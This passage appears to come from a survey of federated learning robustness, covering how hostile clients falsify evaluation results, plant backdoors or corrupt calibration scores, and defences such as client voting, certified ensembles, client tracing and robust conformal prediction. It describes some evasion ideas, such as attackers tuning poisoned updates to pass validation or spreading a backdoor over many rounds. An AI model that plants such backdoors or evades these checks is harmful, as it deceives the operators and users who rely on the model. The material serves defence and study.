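The damage can be much greater if the server weights clients by the number of examples they claim to have tested. Suppose 19 honest stations together report 855 right answers out of 950, and one hostile station claims the model got all 1,000 of its test examples wrong. The overall accuracy falls from 90% to 855/1,950, or 44%. Giving every client the same weight, or capping the count, prevents this.

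A robust average such as the median also limits the effect of false reports, but it hides real differences between clients. If 17 city stations report 94% and three rural ones report 67%, the median is 94%. The operator would release the model without learning that it often fails at rural stations.

Secure aggregation makes both problems harder to notice. If the server receives only the total number of right answers, it can't see the two zeros or the three poor rural scores. A zero-knowledge proof that each count lies in the permitted range wouldn't expose the false reports, because zero is a valid count.

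### What an average doesn't show

The operator therefore needs results for each group of clients as well as the average. The group results are less precise because each group is smaller. The three rural stations have 150 examples in total, so the margin of error for their 67% accuracy is at least 7.5 points, and larger if the stations differ from each other. An operator who wants to know whether rural accuracy is above 70% would have to test more rural stations.

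Looking at the clients with the lowest scores also helps, though some low scores are due to chance. If the model were exactly 90% accurate at all 20 stations and each tested 50 examples, the lowest score would typically be about 82%. Retesting the model at that station on new examples would show whether there is a real problem.

A single hostile client can make the lowest score meaningless by reporting zero. If the operator expects at most two false reports, the third-lowest score is safer. At least one of the three lowest reports must be honest, so the third-lowest score can't be below the lowest honest score. It also can't be above the third-lowest honest score, since false high reports don't remove the honest low ones. In the example, the third-lowest score is 67% whether two of the city stations report their true scores, zero or 100%.

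Backdoors are harder to find, even with separate results for every group, because they may not produce a poor score in any of them. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary inputs. A test with 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of not containing it. If the trigger appears once, it adds one mistake to about 100 others. The operator would need about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, and an attacker may choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary data.

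### Letting clients vote on each new model

Planting a backdoor can have side effects, however. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, compare the errors that successive versions of the global model make on each class. Their method needs only the global model, so it works with secure aggregation. In each round:

1. The server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new model and the 21 most recent versions that passed the test.
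2. On its own data, each client measures how often each version misses examples of each class and how often it wrongly predicts that class.
3. The client calculates how much these error rates changed from one version to the next.
4. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusually far from the earlier ones.
5. The server discards the new model and returns to the previous one if enough clients vote to reject.

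In step 4, the client uses the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own nearest neighbours. A client whose error rate on birds usually changes by half a percentage point between rounds would therefore treat a jump of four percentage points as suspicious, but the same jump might be normal early in training.

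Andreina and colleagues tested this with 100 clients on CIFAR-10, where the attacker wanted the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. No validating client had such photographs. With a history of this length, a minimum of five votes and a model that had already stabilised, the clients rejected every poisoned model and only 2% to 3% of the good ones. A server that ran the same test alone on its own data also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of the good models. On handwritten characters from 3,550 clients, the vote made no mistakes, but there the attacker relabelled a whole class, which is easier to notice than a rare trigger.

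The results depend on the length of the history. When clients compared only the last ten changes on the handwriting task, they missed every attack. With 30 changes on CIFAR-10, they missed up to 60%. An operator would have to find a suitable length without knowing what a real attack looks like.

The perfect detection rate is also based on few attacks. The experiment on the stable CIFAR-10 model injected at most three poisoned updates in each of five runs. Even if clients catch 15 out of 15 independent attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

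The server must also allow for validators that lie. If three of ten are hostile, the server must require at least four votes to reject a model, or those three could block every model by themselves. At least four of the seven honest validators must then notice an attack for the server to reject it without hostile votes. Andreina and colleagues likewise estimate that ten validators can include three hostile ones if about half of the honest ones misjudge the model.

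They also tried an attacker who knew about the test and adjusted each poisoned update until it passed on the attacker's own data. The clients' vote missed 11% of these attacks in one of three settings and none in the others. When the server also voted, none got through. The attacks presumably did so badly because the attacker couldn't see the validators' data. This protection weakens if clients hold similar data.

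All these attacks tried to insert the backdoor in a single round. An attacker might instead spread the change over many rounds so that no step looks unusual. Each accepted model would then become part of the history that clients use to judge the next one.

Each validating client also has to download the model history, which is about 200 MB when each model is 10 MB. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce this to about 20 MB.

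### Certificates from many separate models

A vote can only detect attacks that leave visible traces. Certified robustness provides a proof that a prediction stays the same if at most a stated number of clients are hostile, whatever they send. One way to get this proof is to train many models on different clients and use the majority prediction.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups that don't overlap, trains a model in each group, and has the models vote on each prediction. A hostile client can corrupt only its own group's model. Suppose there are 50 groups, and 35 of the models classify a photograph as a cat and 15 as a dog. In the worst case, each hostile client is in a different group and changes one vote from "cat" to "dog". Nine hostile clients would reduce the result to 26 to 24, so the prediction survives any nine, but ten could produce a tie.

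In general, if the winning label has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up has $n_z$, the prediction is safe against

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

hostile clients, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The operator doesn't know whether the 35 to 15 result already includes corrupted votes. But if at most nine clients are hostile, replacing them with honest ones could change at most nine votes, so "cat" would still win.

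Researchers summarise these guarantees with certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the ensemble classifies correctly and for which the proof covers at least $m$ hostile clients. Cao, Zhang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST for $m = 100$, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups. With more heterogeneous data, the figure was at most 74%.

An earlier version, in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), trained each model on a random selection of clients, so the same client could influence several models. With 500 models, each trained on ten of 1,000 clients, certified accuracy on MNIST was 88% against 20 hostile clients and fell to zero at 61.

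This limit arises partly because 500 models are only a sample of all the possible groups of ten. If $m$ of $n$ clients are hostile and each model uses $k$, the share of possible groups with at least one hostile member is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The winner's lead must be more than twice the share of groups that contain a hostile client. With 20 hostile clients, that share is 18%, so a vote of 69% to 31% is just enough. With 61 hostile clients, the share is 47% and the lead must exceed 93.7 points. Even if all 500 models agree, the statistical test that Cao, Jia and Gong use can only establish a lead slightly below 93.7 points.

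### What the certificates cost

Without an attack, a single model trained on all the clients was more accurate than the ensemble in both papers. A model that learns from two clients has far less data than one that learns from 1,000, and voting only partly makes up for this. With more groups, the ensemble can withstand more hostile clients, but it becomes less accurate when nobody attacks. When Cao, Zhang and colleagues tried existing attacks, a single model did about as well as the ensemble or better if few clients were hostile, but the ensemble did better if many were.

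Training doesn't have to be more work for each client, since each trains with only one group and small groups need fewer rounds. When each client did the same work as in ordinary training, certified accuracy in the heterogeneous test was 73% instead of 74%. But the operator has to store and run 500 models for each prediction. That would be difficult for a phone keyboard but might be manageable for a server handling a few hundred scans a day.

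Ensembles are poorly suited to small consortia. If ten hospitals form five pairs and all five models agree, two hostile hospitals can't change the prediction, because they control at most two of the five votes. But each model is trained on data from only two hospitals, so the consortium loses most of the benefit of training together. Voting can also override a minority that is right, as the median does. For example, the models from seven city stations would outvote those from three rural stations on rural traffic.

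A certificate covers a fixed number of faulty clients, regardless of who controls them. One attacker with 24 false registrations counts as 24 clients toward that limit, and so do 24 honest stations with broken counters. The certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right. If most groups learned from swapped diagnosis codes, the ensemble's wrong predictions would still be certified as robust.

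### Certificates from noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains one model instead of hundreds. After each round, the server scales down the model's weight vector if its length exceeds a limit, then adds random noise to every weight. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and chooses the label they predict most often. If a backdoor has moved the weights only slightly compared with the noise, the copies behave much as they would have without it, and the chosen label stays the same.

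Suppose the winner gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up at most $p_B$. The prediction is safe as long as the difference between the noisy clean models and the noisy poisoned ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is no more than

$$-\log\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)$$

With shares of 0.7 and 0.1, this limit is 0.32. For two fixed models a distance $d$ apart and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $d^2/2\sigma^2$, so the clean model can be up to about $0.8\sigma$ from the poisoned one.

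The operator doesn't have the clean model, so Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can be from it. The limit depends on the size of the trigger, the number of attackers, how many examples they poison and how strongly they scale up their updates. More noise lets the server certify larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. A later test in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) showed the same trade-off.

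CRFL's guarantee is much narrower than an ensemble's. It covers only attackers who all act in the same round and change their training data by a limited amount. The proof also requires a convex loss, and Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on logistic regression, a far simpler model than the networks in most other experiments here. Cao, Zhang and colleagues object that nothing stops a real client from changing its data without limit, so they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero against even one hostile client. Xie and colleagues point out that the ensemble method requires hundreds of models. Neither method is well suited to a large neural network with a few untrusted clients.

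### Deciding whether to release

At each step of the release process that Avent and colleagues describe, the operator should set the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise the operator may be tempted to choose one that the model already meets.

Choosing the best of several candidates also inflates its score. Suppose ten candidate models are all 90% accurate, and the operator tests each on a different set of 20 stations. With the margin of 4.5 points calculated earlier, the best score will average about 93.5% by luck alone. Testing the winner again on new clients removes this inflation.

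For the base stations, the rules and results might look like this:

| Rule set in advance | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The lower end of the interval is at least 85% | 90% ± 4.5 points | Yes |
| The third-lowest client scores at least 75% | 67% | No |
| The new model is better than the current one | 2 points better, ± 1.6 | Yes |

The operator wouldn't release this model everywhere, but could try it in the cities and keep the old model at the rural stations.

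The last row assumes that both models were tested on the same 1,000 examples. Only the new model was right on 45 of them, and only the old one on 25. If the examples are independent, the margin for the difference is 1.6 points. If the operator had tested the models on separate examples, the margin would have been 2.7 points, too wide to show that the new model was better.

A staged release can reveal faults that the test missed. Suppose an operator first sends a keyboard model to 1% of a million phones, chosen at random, and it fails on none of them. The operator can then be 95% confident that the model would fail on less than 0.03% of all phones, but that could still be nearly 300 phones. The operator also has to be able to notice failures. A traffic forecast can be checked against actual traffic within hours or days, and 3GPP, which writes mobile standards, has defined ways to report such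 accuracy, as the section on mobile networks describes. A wrong diagnosis may take months to discover. Low confidence in an individual prediction can give an earlier warning, as the next section explains. But an attacker who controls when the trigger appears can wait until everyone has the model.

Rollback means returning to an earlier model if something goes wrong. The operator has to store that model and the software that runs it, and phones that are offline will keep using the faulty version until they reconnect. The earlier model may also be poisoned if hostile clients were already taking part when the operator trained it. To choose a safe version, the operator needs to know who caused the fault and when they joined.

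### Tracing the clients behind a fault

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a method for finding malicious clients after the model's release. It starts from one input that the model got wrong because of the attack. In one experiment, malicious clients labelled pictures of unripe bananas as cucumbers, so the starting input could be a misclassified picture of an unripe banana that a user reported.

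During training, the server has saved the global model and every client's update in certain rounds, called checkpoints. It can now calculate how much each client pushed the model towards answering "cucumber" for this picture. If $x$ is the picture, $y$ the wrong label, $w_t$ the global model in round $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ the update from client $i$ and $\alpha_t$ the server's learning rate, then the client's influence is

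$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^{(i)}$$

The sum covers the checkpoints in which the client took part. The influence is positive if the client's updates tended to lower the loss for the wrong answer.

Honest clients with many pictures of real cucumbers can also have a high score, because their updates make the model more likely to answer "cucumber" in general. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, for a different input labeled "cucumber", which can be a picture of a real cucumber or even a random image. Hostile clients should have a high first score and a low second one, while honest clients with many cucumber pictures should score high on both.

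The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and sets aside the groups whose average first score is not positive. For each remaining group, it divides the total second score by the total first score. It accuses a group if the result is no higher than the same ratio for all the remaining groups together. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Clients | First score, each | Second score, each | Ratio |
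|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hostile | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 honest, many cucumbers | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| All six together | 44 in total | 38 in total | 0.86 |

The method flags the two hostile clients but not the other four. Honest clients with few cucumbers, whose first scores are usually low or negative, have already dropped out.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one of tweets, with 20 of the 100 clients attacking in every round. They report that the method accurately identified the hostile clients, even when the attackers adapted to it. They also prove that the two scores separate hostile clients from honest ones, but the proof requires every client to take part in every checkpoint round, and they acknowledge that its assumptions may not hold in practice.

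In the final comparison, the ratio for all the groups together is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. The method could therefore flag a client as malicious even if the model made an ordinary mistake and no client was hostile. With two honest groups whose ratios are 1.2 and 1.5, it would flag the first. Jia and colleagues adapt FLForensics to check whether an error came from an attack, and an operator should run this check before expelling any client.

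The checkpoints limit what the method can find. Bagdasaryan's attacker needed only one round to plant a backdoor, and if the server saves every tenth round, it has a 90% chance of missing that round. Saving more rounds takes more storage. For a 10 MB model with 100 clients and 50 checkpoints, the updates alone take up about 50 GB, which a consortium can easily store.

Privacy is a greater obstacle than storage. The method doesn't work under secure aggregation, and without secure aggregation the server has to keep an archive that could reveal the clients' data if stolen.

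If tracing succeeds, the operator still has to repair the model. It can retrain without the accused clients or use a method such as FedRecover, which Jia and colleagues cite as a way to recover a clean model without retraining from scratch. The same scores should also point to an honest hospital whose swapped codes caused a wrong diagnosis, and that hospital could then correct its labels and rejoin the training.

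## How much confidence a single prediction deserves

Even a model that passes its release tests gets some inputs wrong, and an operator who is about to act on one prediction wants to know how likely that prediction is to be right. A classifier seems to answer this question itself, because it gives every label a probability. The last step of the network, the softmax, computes these probabilities from the labels' scores $z_c$:

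$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax formula turns a model's outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, but it doesn't make them match how often the model is right. Training tends to push the predicted label's probability too high. As long as the correct label has a probability below 1, another pass over the example raises it, even if the model already classifies that example correctly. A large network can end up assigning probabilities near 1 on almost all of its training examples. It then assigns similar probabilities on new inputs, where it makes more mistakes.

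### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it states a probability of 80%. To measure this, researchers sort test predictions into bins by the probability of the chosen label. They then average the gap between stated probability and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{|b_g|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b_g) - \text{conf}(b_g)\bigr|$$

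The expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated probabilities and its accuracy, computed over groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities and weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with an average stated probability of 95% and gets 51 right (85%), then makes 40 with an average of 70% and gets 26 right (65%). The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

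Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. For example, a model might state 90% confidence for every prediction but be right 94% of the time at 17 city stations and 67% of the time at three rural ones. Its calibration error over all 20 stations is almost zero. If the operator computes the error at each station and then averages the results, the error is about 7 points.

*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (Singha, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2025) measures how federated training affects calibration when adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, to new image collections. One common way to adapt CLIP is prompt tuning, which leaves the network unchanged and trains a few vectors that replace words in the description. On CIFAR-100, prompt tuning gave a calibration error of 1.9% with central data and 9.3% with 100 clients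 whose data was heterogeneous. The researchers explain that such clients pull the shared model away from the one that central training would produce, and that changes to the prompts directly alter the gaps between the classes' scores.

Part of the increase may come from how Singha and colleagues measured it. They computed the federated error at each client and then averaged. If the 10,000 test images were divided evenly, each client had 100, or ten in each of ten equally full bins. When a model is right 70% of the time, its accuracy on ten images differs from 70% by 11 points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then appear to have an error of several points.

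Comparisons between federated methods should be less affected, since they all have the same problem. LoRA, which trains small additions to the network's own weights, gave an error of 6.7% and an accuracy of 83.7%. With prompt tuning, the lowest error was 8.9% and the highest accuracy was 74.8%. Neither adding a penalty for poor calibration to the training loss nor replacing federated averaging with other training algorithms made much difference.

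### Correcting the probabilities after training

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature $\tau$, before the softmax. If two labels have scores of 4 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is 98%. At a temperature of 2, the scores become 2 and 0, and the confidence falls to 88%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The operator chooses the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples kept out of training.

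In *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2025), each client fits the temperature to its own data, and the server averages the results over several rounds. The paper compares this with binning, in which clients count how often each label is right in each range of predicted probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 90% to 100% for 1,000 images, and 820 of them are cats, the corrected probability is 82%. The server needs only the total counts, which secure aggregation can provide.

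Plain binning can damage the model when clients hold different classes. If no client in the first rounds has any cats, every "cat" prediction is counted as wrong, and the corrected probability for "cat" is zero. Maddock and colleagues therefore average the corrected and original probabilities, weighting the corrected one by $\alpha$, the share of all examples of that class that the server has counted so far. With $\alpha = 0.25$, an original 95% and a corrected 82% give 0.25 × 82% + 0.75 × 95% ≈ 92%.

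The table shows their results after 12 rounds. For the image datasets, 100 clients held very different mixes of classes. The errors are smaller than the figures for CLIP because they are averages over all classes, most of which have a probability near zero for any given input.

| Dataset | Before correction | Temperature scaling | Weighted binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.11% | 2.43% | 2.50% |
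| CIFAR-100 | 0.94% | 0.34% | 0.29% |
| SVHN | 2.05% | 2.17% | 1.48% |
| Shakespeare (next character) | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.20% |

Correction made the Shakespeare model slightly worse, so the calibration error is worth measuring first. Maddock and colleagues recommend binning if the server can spare about 30 rounds. If the server adds noise for differential privacy, which guarantees that the result hardly depends on any one client, they prefer temperature scaling, because its single number is easier to protect than the hundreds of counts used in binning.

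The model is underconfident in the cities and overconfident in the countryside. Neither method can correct both, because a single temperature shifts confidence in the same direction at every station. The experiments also assume that every station follows the protocol. If eight stations report a temperature of 1.5 and two hostile ones report 20, the average is 5.2, and a prediction that should have a corrected probability of 94% gets 68%. Using the median instead would keep the temperature at 1.5.

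### Ensembles and Bayesian models

An ensemble consists of several models trained separately, for example from different random starting weights. If five models give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.65, and the operator can tell from the spread that the answer depends on random differences in training. The server has to keep all five models because averaging the weights of models with different starting points works badly, as McMahan found. Training all five on every client takes five times as much communication as training one.

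Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence when clients are heterogeneous. If all five models learned mostly from city stations, they may agree on the same wrong forecast for a rural one. Training each model on a different group of clients, as FLCert does, makes such gaps in the training data easier to detect, but the models will also disagree where the groups legitimately differ. A hostile client that takes part in training all five models can plant the same backdoor in each.

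Bayesian methods give each weight a range of plausible values, usually a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The model makes its prediction with many random draws from these curves and averages the results. If the clients' curves come from independent data and there is no other prior information, the server can combine them by weighting each mean by $1/\sigma^2$:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_k \mu_k/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}$$

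Suppose a city station reports 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a rural one reports −1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined mean is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.09. This is smaller than either station's standard deviation, even though their reports disagree sharply, because the formula treats them as two measurements of the same quantity. A hostile station can also determine the combined mean almost alone by claiming a standard deviation of 0.001.

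Some evidence indicates that Bayesian methods help when data are scarce. *Distribution-Level AirComp for Wireless Federated Learning under Data Scarcity and Heterogeneity* (2025) reports large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy for the non-Bayesian methods in its comparison. It also notes that temperature scaling needs a fairly large validation set, which small wireless devices can't easily provide.

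### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't need trustworthy probabilities. It turns any model's output into a set or interval that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%:

1. The operator sets aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. It runs the model on each one and computes a score that is higher the worse the prediction. For a forecast this can be the size of the error, $|y - \hat y|$. For a classifier it can be $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the true label.
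3. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position $\lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$ from the bottom as the threshold $q$ (the brackets mean rounding up).
4. For a new forecast $\hat y$, it reports the interval from $\hat y - q$ to $\hat y + q$. For a new image, it reports every label whose score would be at most $q$.

Suppose nine base stations have 11 calibration scores each, 99 in total. Since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is an error of 20 Mbit/s and the model forecasts 150 Mbit/s for tonight, the interval runs from 130 to 170 Mbit/s. For a classifier with a threshold of 0.8, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. An image with probabilities of 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "horse" gets the set {cat, dog}.

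The guarantee comes from ranking the new example's score, which is still unknown, together with the other 99. If the new example is no different in kind from the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold. The argument holds even if the model is badly calibrated or poor.

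The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. A particular threshold's coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 scores, and by about 0.3 points with 9,000.

### A client unlike the rest

The counting argument assumes the examples are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. The assumption fails if traffic has changed since calibration, or if the new example comes from a client whose data differ from those of the other clients.

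Suppose eight of the nine stations are in cities and one is in the countryside, where the model makes larger errors. The threshold covers 90 of the 99 scores, as intended, but it covers 84 of the 88 city scores (about 95%) and only 6 of the 11 rural ones (about 55%).

The rural station could set its own threshold from its own scores. With 11 scores, the rule selects the largest, so one strange night determines the width of every interval. With fewer than nine scores, 90% coverage would require an infinitely wide interval.

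*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that Lu and colleagues published in 2023 for clients with different data. It requires only that the examples within each client are exchangeable, and that the new example comes from one of these clients, chosen with probability proportional to its number of scores plus one. With $N$ scores from $K$ clients, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil 0.9\,(N+K) \rceil$. For the nine stations, this is the 98th score. The 90th would guarantee only 90/108, or 83%, under this weaker assumption. With 1,000 scores per station, the two rules would pick almost the same threshold. The guarantee is still an average over clients, so coverage can be poor at a rural station if the city stations make up for it. It also doesn't cover a station that joins later.

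### Finding the threshold without collecting the scores

Clients may not want to send their scores, because these reveal something about their data. In Lu's method, clients instead send compact summaries called sketches, which the server uses to estimate the threshold. If the estimate is off by 1% of the ranks, coverage can fall about one percentage point further below the target. In Humbert and colleagues' method, each client sends a single message containing a high quantile of its own scores, and the server takes a quantile of those.

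A histogram is the simplest summary. Each client counts its scores in fixed ranges, and the server adds up the counts. Suppose 84 of the 99 scores are below 15 Mbit/s, nine are between 15 and 20, and six are above 20. The 90th smallest score is between 15 and 20, so the server can safely round it up to 20. Secure aggregation can compute these totals.

### How false scores move the threshold

One hostile client among the nine can make every interval useless. If it reports 11 errors of 10,000 Mbit/s as its scores, only 88 honest scores remain, so the 90th smallest is 10,000 and the forecast of 150 becomes 150 ± 10,000 Mbit/s. Coverage rises to 100%. At a 90% target, any group that supplies more than about a tenth of the scores can do this.

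False low scores are harder to notice because the intervals become narrower, which looks like an improvement. If three of the nine clients send only zeros, these fill the lowest 33 places. The 90th smallest score is then the 57th smallest of the 66 honest ones, and coverage for the honest clients falls to 57/67, or about 85%. In general, if a share $f$ of the scores are zeros, honest coverage is roughly

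$$\frac{0.9 - f}{1 - f}$$

This gives 87.5% when the hostile share is 20% and 83% when it is 40%. The server could not detect the shortfall by checking coverage against the scores it had received, because 90% of those scores are at or below the threshold.

### Rob-FCP

Rob-FCP, by Kang and colleagues, removes such clients before the server computes the threshold. Each client reports the share of its scores in each range. The server measures the distance between every pair of these histograms and averages each client's distances to its nearest neighbours, much as Krum does with updates. If it expects $K_b$ honest clients, it uses the $K_b - 1$ nearest neighbours, keeps the $K_b$ clients with the lowest averages, and calculates the threshold from their scores.

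They tested it with 40% of the clients hostile and a target of 90%. Each cell gives the coverage in per cent and the average number of labels in a set. (The papers on this subject use the names "coverage attack" and "efficiency attack" in opposite senses, so the columns describe the effect instead.)

| Dataset | Threshold too low, no defence | Threshold too low, Rob-FCP | Threshold too high, no defence | Threshold too high, Rob-FCP |
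|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 labels | 80.5 / 1.3 | 89.9 / 1.8 | 100 / 10 | 90.2 / 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 labels | 82.9 / 1.8 | 89.7 / 2.3 | 100 / 10 | 89.2 / 2.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 labels | 82.5 / 28 | 90.3 / 43 | 100 / 200 | 90.4 / 44 |
| Sleep stages, 6 labels | 83.5 / 1.1 | 90.1 / 1.4 | 100 / 6 | 90.1 / 1.4 |

Coverage without a defence is close to the 83% that the formula predicts. When hostile clients added random noise to their scores, Rob-FCP's coverage was between 90% and 93%. It also stayed near 90% in tests where the clients' mixes of classes were more or less similar.

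The mathematical guarantee is much weaker when honest clients differ. One of the terms by which coverage may fall short of the target is

$$\frac{N_m\,\sigma}{n_b\,(1-\tau)}$$

Here $N_m$ is the total number of hostile scores, $n_b$ is the number of scores at the honest client with the fewest, $\tau$ is the ratio of hostile to honest clients, and $\sigma$ is the largest difference between two honest clients' expected histograms. Suppose there are ten clients with the same number of scores each, and two of the clients are hostile. If the two honest clients that differ most do so in where 5% of their scores fall, $\sigma$ is 0.1. The term is then 0.27, which lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 63%. The term doesn't shrink if all the clients collect more data at the same rate.

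Rob-FCP requires that honest clients outnumber hostile ones, and that the server can see each client's histogram and knows how many scores each client really has. Kang and colleagues argue that the server learns these counts during training, but it usually has to rely on what clients report, as with $n_k$ in federated averaging. A hostile client can also keep its histogram close to the honest ones, though this limits the damage it can do. If two of ten clients move 5% of their scores from above the threshold to zero, honest coverage falls only to 89%.

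### Protecting training as well as calibration

Rob-FCP assumes that nobody attacked the model during training. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) combines Rob-FCP's filter with a training method in which the server and a client exchange only a random part of the model each round, such as 15 of 50 weights. If a hostile client adds random noise with a variance of 0.1 to every weight it sends, the expected squared length of that noise is 5 when it sends all 50 weights and 1.5 when it sends 15.

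A longer journal version, *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026), adds theory and more experiments. It also explains why the two stages depend on each other. A poisoned model makes larger and more varied errors at honest clients, so their histograms spread out and false histograms become harder to recognise.

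The table gives the journal version's results on simulated data. In both stages, 20 of the 100 clients were hostile, and during training they added random noise to their updates.

| Training | Filter on scores | Coverage and width, false low scores | Coverage and width, false high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No | 87.5% / 1.89 | 100% / 7.78 |
| Plain averaging (Rob-FCP) | Yes | 90.0% / 2.04 | 90.0% / 2.04 |
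| Partial sharing, 20% of weights | Yes | 90.0% / 1.62 | 90.0% / 1.62 |
| Median | Yes | 90.0% / 0.44 | 90.0% / 0.44 |
| Median and partial sharing | Yes | 90.0% / 0.50 | 90.0% / 0.50 |

The filter restores the coverage, and a better-trained model makes the intervals narrower. Partial sharing helps here, but taking the median of the updates helps far more. The main advantage of partial sharing over the median is that it reduces communication by 80%, and an operator can use both.

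The benefit also varies in size between the two papers. Rob-FCP's intervals were 1.8 times as wide as those with partial sharing in the conference paper, but 1.16 times as wide in the journal version's main comparison. Both tests used 50 weights, shared 15 of them and had 20 hostile clients in 100, but the conference test had slightly more frequent attacks and differently generated data. On real measurements of superconductors, where the task is to predict the temperature at which a material starts to superconduct, intervals were 64 kelvins wide with partial sharing and 74 kelvins wide with Rob-FCP. With no filter, false high scores widened the intervals to 365 kelvins.

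Partial sharing reduces honest contributions by the same factor as hostile ones. This helps against random noise, which tends to cancel out over many rounds, but there is less reason to expect it to stop a steady push in one direction. The test with Baruch's attack fits this explanation. When the hostile clients also sent false low scores in calibration, the intervals were 0.51 wide with partial sharing and 0.43 without it. Lari and colleagues say Rob-FCP may be preferable against this attack if communication isn't a constraint.

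When 40 of 100 clients were hostile and sent reversed, enlarged updates, training with plain averaging failed completely, while partial sharing gave 89.9% coverage and an interval width of 0.53, close to the median's 0.50. The benefit was small for a neural network with 210,945 weights that predicts a song's release year. With two of ten clients hostile, its intervals averaged 27.6 years wide with partial sharing and 28.9 without it, and the widths varied by about four years between runs.

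The theory covers only linear models and random noise that doesn't depend on which weights the client shares. An attacker who knows in advance which weights will be shared could adapt to that selection, and Lari and colleagues leave that case for future work.

### When the number of hostile clients is unknown

In their basic form, both filters must be given the number of clients to remove, and as with the trimmed mean, setting it too high or too low does harm. In the example with eight city stations and one rural station, removing the honest rural station lowers the threshold, so rural coverage falls further below 90%.

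Kang and colleagues estimate the number of dishonest clients by trying every possible value. For each value, the server fits a normal distribution to the histograms it would keep. It then chooses the value for which the kept histograms fit that distribution best compared with the rejected ones. In their experiments, the estimates were close to the true number and coverage stayed near the target. But the proof assumes that all honest histograms come from the same distribution. The published formula is also undefined when there are no clients to reject, so a server would need some other way to recognise that all its clients are honest.

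Lari and colleagues instead take the median histogram and remove clients that are unusually far from it. They judge what is unusual using the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a client's distance and the median distance. A minority of extreme values can't inflate this measure much. With 20 hostile clients among 100, the rule removed all 20 and about one honest client on average, and coverage stayed at 90%.

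These tests gave each client 1,000 calibration examples and sorted the scores into 100 ranges. A station with 11 scores can fill at most 11 of them, so the histograms of two honest stations may not overlap at all. Small clients would need coarser histograms, which make false scores harder to detect. In the superconductor test, a filter with only 25 ranges missed more than a quarter of the clients that had added random noise to their scores.

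### What 90% coverage leaves open

Coverage can be valid even if the model is nearly useless. If poisoning increases every error tenfold, the calibration scores grow as well, and the interval around a forecast of 150 Mbit/s widens from ± 20 to ± 200. Such intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time, but they are too wide for an operator to plan with. Interval width is therefore worth tracking from one model version to the next, because a sudden increase may be a sign of poisoning or of false calibration scores.

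A backdoor can leave both the coverage and the width almost unchanged. Suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 99.9% whenever a car has racing stripes, and one in 10,000 inputs shows such a car. The prediction set for these inputs is {bird}, which is always wrong but looks highly certain because it contains a single label. Overall coverage falls only from 90% to 89.99%. Recalibration wouldn't help, because a calibration set of ordinary size probably contains no striped cars.

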